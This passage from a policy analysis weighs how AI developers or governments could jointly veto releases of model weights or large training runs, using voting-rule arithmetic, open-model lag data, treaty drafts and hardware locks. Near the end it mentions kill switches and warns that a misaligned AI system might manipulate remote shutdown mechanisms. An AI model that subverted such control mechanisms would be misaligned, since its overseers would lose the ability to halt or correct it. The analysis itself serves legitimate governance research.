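All these figures assume independent errors. If the outsiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one wrongly publishes is about 32% with three outsiders and 54% with ten. These chances are lower than with independent errors, but still far above the 0.01% under a veto when everyone belongs to the group that holds it.

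### Rules that stop at the border

A government could require every developer in its territory to join the veto agreement, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse would then arise between nations.

The two countries with the most capable developers both encourage publication to some extent. Commey notes that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and that China's plan of the same month calls for cross-border open-source communities. Both countries also have controls, but at different points. American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services impose duties on companies that operate them in China, but give the government no way to recall copies of a model held abroad.

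A veto by either government would therefore leave the other country's developers free to publish. A treaty between the two governments could cover developers in both countries, but not those in a third country.

### How much time a block buys

Developers that publish weights are usually some months behind the best closed models, so a veto can delay public access even if it cannot prevent it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this lag with an index that combines many tests into one score. Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

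The estimates vary with the skill and the date:

| Evaluator | Published or tested | Capability | Lag of the leading open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

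The October 2026 figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, the open model with the best cyber score at the time. It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI found it had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, and the two organisations use different tests.

If these lags persist, blocking the release of a frontier model would delay public access to comparable cyber capabilities by roughly four to seven months. Blocking a model that is already three months behind the frontier would delay access by one to four months, and blocking one that is seven months behind would not delay it at all. These delays would not accumulate. If members blocked every release for ten years and outsiders kept pace, the public would stay a few months behind the frontier.

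Even that might be too pessimistic. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber capability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Outsiders might also decide against publishing a more dangerous model, or fall behind if they could no longer learn from the members' models.

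A model that lags can still do damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Open models are also often cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

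AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before the same capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Four to seven months may be enough to fix a known flaw in widely used software, but it would help much less against the engineered virus that Amodei fears if a defence takes years to develop. The cyber figures also don't measure how far open models trail in biology, so a block there could last for a shorter or longer time.

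### Who makes better use of the delay

Delay is useful only if it holds back attackers more than defenders. Commey's model separates three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy a hosted one, buy access through an intermediary or use one released abroad. Opportunistic attackers will misuse a model if it is easy to get but won't look for a substitute. Defenders include thousands of software maintainers and organisations, many with little money.

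The developer chooses among four policies. It can keep controlled access, hosting the model or restricting who can use it. It can open a defender-first window, giving selected defenders an early copy and publishing the weights later. Or it can publish the weights immediately, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, but that many opportunistic attackers won't.

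If the developer withholds the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, per year. The average wait is 1/λ, and the chance of having a substitute after t years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

The rates of independent routes to release add up. If three routes would each take three years on average, the average wait for the first release is one year. Each new outside developer that might publish therefore shortens the wait.

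In the baseline case, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute anyway. Publishing immediately would therefore raise the share with access at that point by 39 percentage points among adversaries and 50 among defenders. Commey proves more generally that withholding gives an access advantage to whichever group finds substitutes faster.

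The result can also favour secrecy. If the adversaries' rate is 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5, publishing adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability after a year as to the defenders'. Opportunistic attackers, who would hardly ever find a substitute, gain almost the full benefit of a release in either case. Blocking a release may therefore keep a dangerous model from thousands of less capable people even if it barely delays a hostile government.

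Commey compares the policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time, including the permanent harm of releasing something nobody can withdraw. He then repeats the calculation for 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline case (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
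| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Each policy is best under some combinations of conditions. Controlled access, the policy closest to a lasting veto, is best in 25.3% of combinations when adversaries are slowest to find substitutes and in 12.9% when they are fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse matters more. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when such misuse is low and in 38.2% when it is high.

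These percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions tested, not the chances that each policy is right. This is a single-author preprint with illustrative inputs, and nobody has measured how long either group takes to find an adequate substitute. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrows the range of assumptions and in 32.3% when he widens it. The model is more useful for working out what someone who wants to block a release would have to show.

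For simplicity, Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, which rules out events that give both groups a substitute at the same time, such as an outsider's open release. After such a release, attackers lose their advantage in finding substitutes, and the outcome depends on who can use the published model sooner. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so a national laboratory could probably use it long before a small hospital could.

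Outsiders also limit how long a defender-first window can last. The best window in the baseline case is 1.72 years, but members cannot guarantee defenders that much time if an outsider may publish an equivalent model in seven months. Commey assumes that selected defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection. On that assumption, they would deploy it within a four-month window and before adversaries found a substitute 50% of the time, rising to 63% with a seven-month window. If, on average, deployment took two years and finding a substitute took three months, defenders would succeed only 11% of the time, even with a one-year window.

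The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates what defenders could lose if a veto blocked a model's release. Its security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers using commercial hosted models, but the models refused because the material included real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2 on its own machines. A member worried about cyberattacks would have had good reason to block that model, since it was then the strongest open-weight model on AISI's cyber tests. Z.ai published it, so the defenders had an alternative to the hosted models. Commey warns against drawing too much from one incident, because nobody tested the hosted and open models on the same material under the same conditions.

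### When one release loosens other companies' rules

An outsider's release can also change what other developers are willing to release. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk", the highest level, if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

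The Decoder describes the exception as an option to adjust requirements after another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the overall level of risk does not rise. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

One sensible argument for such an exception is that strict safeguards on a model prevent little misuse if an equivalent model is already public, and they may send legitimate users to the less careful company. Suppose the value of a release changes from −1 to −0.2 once an outsider has published something similar. The chance that at least one of five developers, each acting alone, also publishes then rises from 58% to 93%, but each further release does a fifth as much harm.

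Small increases in risk add up over a series of releases. If ten developers in turn each raised the existing risk by a tenth, it would end up 2.6 times as high, and the outsider that released first would have caused more harm than its own model could.

This strengthens the case for stopping the first release, because the harm from a wrong release includes the harm from the releases it encourages. A veto could even restrain some developers outside the group whose policies relax only after a competitor releases. But one outsider without such a policy is enough to start the same sequence, and the members would then be under pressure to follow.

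Anthropic changed its policy for a related reason. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer reported that version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argues that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

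GovAI mentions another of Anthropic's reasons, which would also apply to a veto. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached a higher level of capability could trigger very expensive precautions or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. If a group voted only on models above some level of danger, its members would have the same incentive to test less thoroughly or interpret the results generously. Outsiders would strengthen that incentive, since they could publish without declaring anything.

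A company that pauses alone could be overtaken by any competitor. A shared veto over larger training runs would give each member some assurance that the other members could not overtake it during a pause, but no assurance about outsiders. If the members led the strongest outsider by four months, as Epoch AI's general index suggests for open-weight developers, they could lose that lead by blocking training for longer than that.

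## How could a veto be written to limit needless blocking?

Careful wording can reduce the number of useful releases that members of a veto agreement block, though it can't bind developers outside the agreement. Drafters must decide which steps the rule covers, who votes, how many yes votes a step needs, what happens if members reach no decision, how long a block lasts, whether objectors must give reasons, and who can overrule them. Almost every choice that reduces needless blocks also lets a few more bad releases through, but some of these tradeoffs are much better than others.

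### What the rule covers and who votes

The drafters could limit the veto to publishing the weights of models above some level of dangerous capability, and exempt hosted access, minor updates and safer replacements for models already public. Most releases would then never come to a vote. If the veto covered every model, the members would have to vote on a speech model for te reo Māori as well as on one that could help someone design a pathogen. Under the narrower rule, however, a dangerous model might not be covered if the tests were too lenient or missed an ability.

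A rule about training runs cannot easily use the same threshold, because there is no finished model to test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty between the United States and China, therefore limits the number of computing operations in a run. Inspectors can measure operations fairly easily, but the limits also restrict harmless runs and become too loose as developers learn to get more from each operation. Somebody has to keep revising the limits, and those revisions need a voting rule too.

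Developers are the obvious voters because they understand the models, but they also compete. The drafters could bar a company from voting on a close rival's release, but that would remove one of the few well-informed votes. They also have to decide whether a developer may vote on its own release. It will nearly always vote yes, so a four-of-five rule then requires only three of the other four members to agree. This raises the chance of a wrong release worth −1 from 0.28% to 1.4% and lowers the chance of wrongly blocking a release worth +1 from 18.1% to 12.1%.

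Independent reviewers would have less to gain from a refusal. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) consider a board that could veto or at least delay one company's deployments. They warn that the company's own staff might assess risks less thoroughly if they relied on the board. Members of a veto group might likewise leave the hard testing to one another. A board also needs protection from the company it reviews. Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following objections to some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

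### Silence, reasons and appeals

The number of yes votes required should depend mainly on the stakes ratio R, as the earlier calculations showed, but its effect can depend heavily on how the rule treats silence. Suppose each of five members fails to answer a tenth of the time, for reasons unrelated to the model. If the rule requires unanimity and counts silence as refusal, the group blocks a good release about 75% of the time, up from 57.8% when everyone answers. If silence counts as consent, the group blocks a good release 54% of the time, and the chance of a wrong release rises only from 0.01% to 0.08%.

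Under a veto, a deadline after which silence means consent reduces blocking and adds little risk of a wrong release, as long as every member gets the test results in time to study them. The deadline adds much more risk under majority rule, where the same rate of silence would raise the chance of a wrong release from 3.1% to 9.6%.

The drafters can also require an objector to state in writing its evidence and what would change its mind. The other members can then judge how strong the objection is and know what to test before voting again. Written reasons make a commercial motive slightly harder to disguise. But a detailed objection may reveal trade secrets or ways to misuse the model, so members might have to submit it to a few vetted assessors instead of circulating it.

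An appeal panel could overrule mistaken or self-interested objections. If releases with four yes votes and one objection went to an independent panel that is right 90% of the time, wrong blocks would fall from 57.8% to about 22%, and wrong releases would rise from 0.01% to about 0.04%. The panel would decide the close cases, so developers and governments would have a strong reason to influence who sits on it.

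### A veto that lasts 90 days

A block can also expire without anyone overruling it. For example, one objection could suspend a release for 90 days, after which it would take two to keep blocking it. A power to delay but not prevent is called a suspensive veto. Britain's House of Lords has one over most bills, which it can delay for about a year.

If five members each follow their own estimate, they all approve a good release immediately 42.2% of the time. In another 39.7% of cases exactly one member objects, and the release goes ahead after 90 days. In the remaining 18.1% at least two object and the block continues. A bad release gets through 0.28% of the time, nearly always after a suspension. If nobody's estimate changes, the final error rates are the same as under a rule requiring four of five approvals, and a lone objection only delays the release to allow time to learn more.

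To estimate the value of that time, suppose there is a 50% chance that every member will learn from tests during the 90 days whether the release is good. The table compares the suspensive veto, full unanimity, and staged hosted access, in which a developer must offer a model on its own servers for 90 days before anyone may publish the weights. Under the first two rules, members vote again after 90 days on any release they have blocked.

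| Rule | Wrong release, nothing learned | Wrong block, nothing learned | Wrong release, 50% chance of learning | Wrong block, 50% chance of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 57.8% | 0.01% | 28.9% |
| One objection suspends, two block | 0.28% | 18.1% | 0.14% | 9.0% |
| Four of five, no suspension | 0.28% | 18.1% | 0.28% | 9.0% |
| Hosting, then each developer decides alone | 57.8% | 0.01% | 28.9% | under 0.01% |
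| Hosting, then four of five | 0.28% | 18.1% | 0.14% | 9.0% |

Compared with an ordinary four-of-five rule, the suspension halves the chance of a wrong release, but that chance was already small, and 39.7% of good releases now wait 90 days. Let c be the share of a good release's value that people lose by waiting, and L the chance of learning the truth in that time. One objection should suspend a release when:

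R > 149 × c / L

Here 149 is the threshold calculated earlier for a permanent veto with independent errors. If the wait reduces the model's value by 2.5% and L is 50%, a suspension is worthwhile when R exceeds about 7.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, this threshold falls to about 0.3, so a suspension would be worthwhile even if a wrong block did three times as much harm as a wrong release. But if a 90-day wait would halve the model's value because newer models are about to overtake it, the threshold for independent errors is 149 again. Full unanimity is still the better rule when R is above 149, because the group should then keep blocking even if it has learned nothing.

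Hosting the model during the wait lowers c, because customers already get much of the benefit, and raises L, because the developer can watch what they do with the model. If c fell to 1% and L rose to 70%, R would have to exceed only about 2. A vote is still needed after hosting. If each developer can decide alone, the most optimistic one decides whenever the trial has been inconclusive, and the chance of a wrong release is 28.9%. Hosting followed by a four-of-five vote has almost the same errors as the suspensive veto, but every release has to wait, including those that everyone would have approved at once. Some attackers may also avoid misusing the model while the developer is watching and misuse the weights later.

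If a trial is inconclusive, what happens next depends on the default. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers that make openness depend on demonstrated safety, so the developer would go on hosting the model. Under the suspensive veto, it could publish the weights unless a second member objected.

The rule should also allow only one suspension per release. Otherwise, four members could object one after another and delay a release for almost a year. Even then, one member could delay every release by 90 days, but it could not demand much for its consent. If a release would gain its developer 10 units and the delay would reduce that gain by 2.5%, avoiding the delay is worth only a quarter of a unit to the developer. Two members acting together could still demand far more.

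### Voting rules in proposals for shared control

Proposals for governments to control advanced AI together have very different voting rules. Article III of a September 2025 draft treaty, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up a council of fifteen countries with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto. When the council has to approve an emergency change, it seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by majority. Article IV requires the approval of two-thirds of the council for exceptions to the limits on training.

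The draft treaty between the United States and China came two months later and does contain a veto. The two countries are initially the only members of its council. They can make changes only by consensus, and either can veto decisions of the technical body that administers the treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took, and leave runs below 10^22 unrestricted. A run in between would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the training site, so either could block it. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft, and MIRI's outline, *Summary* (2026), keeps these rules and also requires consensus for amendments.

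This is a true single-member veto over training, but its justification is mainly political and concerns distrust between rivals rather than honest mistakes. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argue that no agreement would be viable without both countries, and that this arrangement gives each the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible.

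In a council of two, a majority vote and unanimity are the same rule. With independent errors like those in the earlier examples, two members would block a good step 29.2% of the time, about half as often as five would under unanimity. The draft doesn't specify which other countries might join the council, so a rule that two governments can accept may become far more obstructive as members are added.

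Under the treaty's emergency procedure, the head of the technical body can lower a training limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. A refusal by either country would therefore loosen the rules, as happened when CCAMLR's measure for spreading out krill fishing expired. If the drafters wanted the veto to favour caution, they could keep an emergency limit in force until both countries agreed to lift it, though a mistaken limit might then last for years.

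Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a supermajority instead. Forethought describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. A group of democracies would jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone, but deploying a model or publishing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Any four of the nine proposed founders could block a release together, but only the United States could block one alone.

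Forethought reasons that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, which makes the plan more acceptable to the United States and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. However, the treaty text in the note's appendix omits the requirement for two-thirds of the founders. Shares bought by companies carry no votes, so if companies bought all of the 23% set aside for new investors, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5%. The United States could then publish the weights without anyone else's consent, unless the treaty counted votes as a proportion of all shares.

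Members would also need the project's approval to train their own models above 10^27 operations. Since this is not on the list of major decisions, approval would require only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* does not claim that the Intelsat model is clearly better than others, such as the physics laboratory CERN.

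Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose giving a single international facility a monopoly on advanced AI. They set no voting rule for what it may train or deploy. The facility would stop building if it could not prove a model safe, but they do not specify how many members would have to accept the proof. *Taking control* (2023) would let MAGIC innovate once world leaders and AI experts had determined that this was safe and beneficial, but it does not specify how many of them must agree.

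*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a mutual veto as one of several ways to keep one country from getting too far ahead. In the simplest version, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power. A more targeted version would cover only large new deployments and training runs that advance the frontier. States would not be expected to use the veto regularly, as it is meant to give lagging states enough leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. The power to demand something in return for consent, which was a drawback of a veto among developers, is the main benefit here.

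### Consulting before going ahead

A group that cannot agree on a veto could require its members to consult one another instead. NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* describes an informal association of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates export controls to limit the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The Australia Group works by consensus, but each country issues its own export licences. Under its no-undercut policy, a member that wants to license an export essentially identical to one that another member has denied must consult that member first, but may then grant the licence anyway. The duty to consult ends when the earlier denial expires or the other member rescinds it.

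For AI, a developer that decided against publishing a model would register its refusal, and anyone with an equivalent model would have to hear its reasons before publishing. Nobody could block a useful release indefinitely, but the most optimistic developer would learn what worried the others. Participating developers would need a test for whether two models are essentially identical, which is harder to define for models than for chemical shipments.

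The policy has no effect until somebody refuses to release. Suppose five developers decide one after another about a release worth −1. The first has nobody to consult and wrongly publishes 15.9% of the time. If the later ones ignored every refusal, the chance that somebody published would be 57.8%, the same as without the policy. If those who favoured release deferred to an earlier refusal half the time, it would be about 40%. If they always deferred, the first developer would in effect decide for everyone, and the chances of publishing this release and of missing a good one would both be 15.9%. That is still better than a veto if the two errors are equally harmful. Requiring developers to notify one another before any release would give the first developer others to consult, though it would go further than the Australia Group does.

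### Keys, chips and encrypted weights

Members could also enforce their votes technically instead of relying on promises. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes AI chips that start a large job only when every party has approved it with a digital signature. Each party signs with its own secret key. Engineers can also design such systems to accept, say, any four of five signatures, so the technique suits a supermajority as well as a veto. Nuclear weapons have comparable locks, called permissive action links, which take more than one authorised person to open.

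Sastry and colleagues cite the original paper on the unilateralist's curse to support the idea, because such a lock would make it harder for one actor to impose enormous effects on everyone else. This may be the closest published work has come to linking the curse with a veto over AI, although the lock would apply to training runs and other large computing jobs rather than to the publication of weights. They add that the lock could also give every veto-holder great power to stop desirable progress, including progress towards the goals the veto is meant to serve. They call the proposal speculative and think it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

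The voters would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, without learning the developer's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs might help, because they let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. Sastry and colleagues think this needs more research.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, that can check what the chip is doing and block anything that breaks the rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set those rules. The second processor would still stop a smuggled chip from taking part in a forbidden training run, an advantage over a treaty that relies only on inspectors.

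Several technical problems remain, however. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that, at least initially, the enclosure could not be considered perfectly secure against someone with unrestricted access to the device. Governments would probably have to register the chips and inspect a random sample for tampering. They would also have to find the many powerful chips already sold without such controls, and the hardware could not stop a country that makes its own chips from leaving the controls out.

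Controls on chips work better for training than for release, because published weights can run on chips without those controls. To control a release, the members would have to control the weights. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed, but only "if technically feasible". A computer ordinarily has to decrypt weights to use them, and anyone who copies them at that point no longer needs the other members' keys. The company that trains the model would also have to do so without ever holding an unprotected copy. If the system required every member's key, losing one key could block a release that everyone supported, whereas a two-thirds rule would still work if a few were lost.

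Forethought would also give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches in the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to take control after the project had built AGI. If each country could use its switch alone, any of the nine could halt the work, even though the voting rule gives that power only to the United States. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers, or an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might manipulate such a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computers that people depend on.
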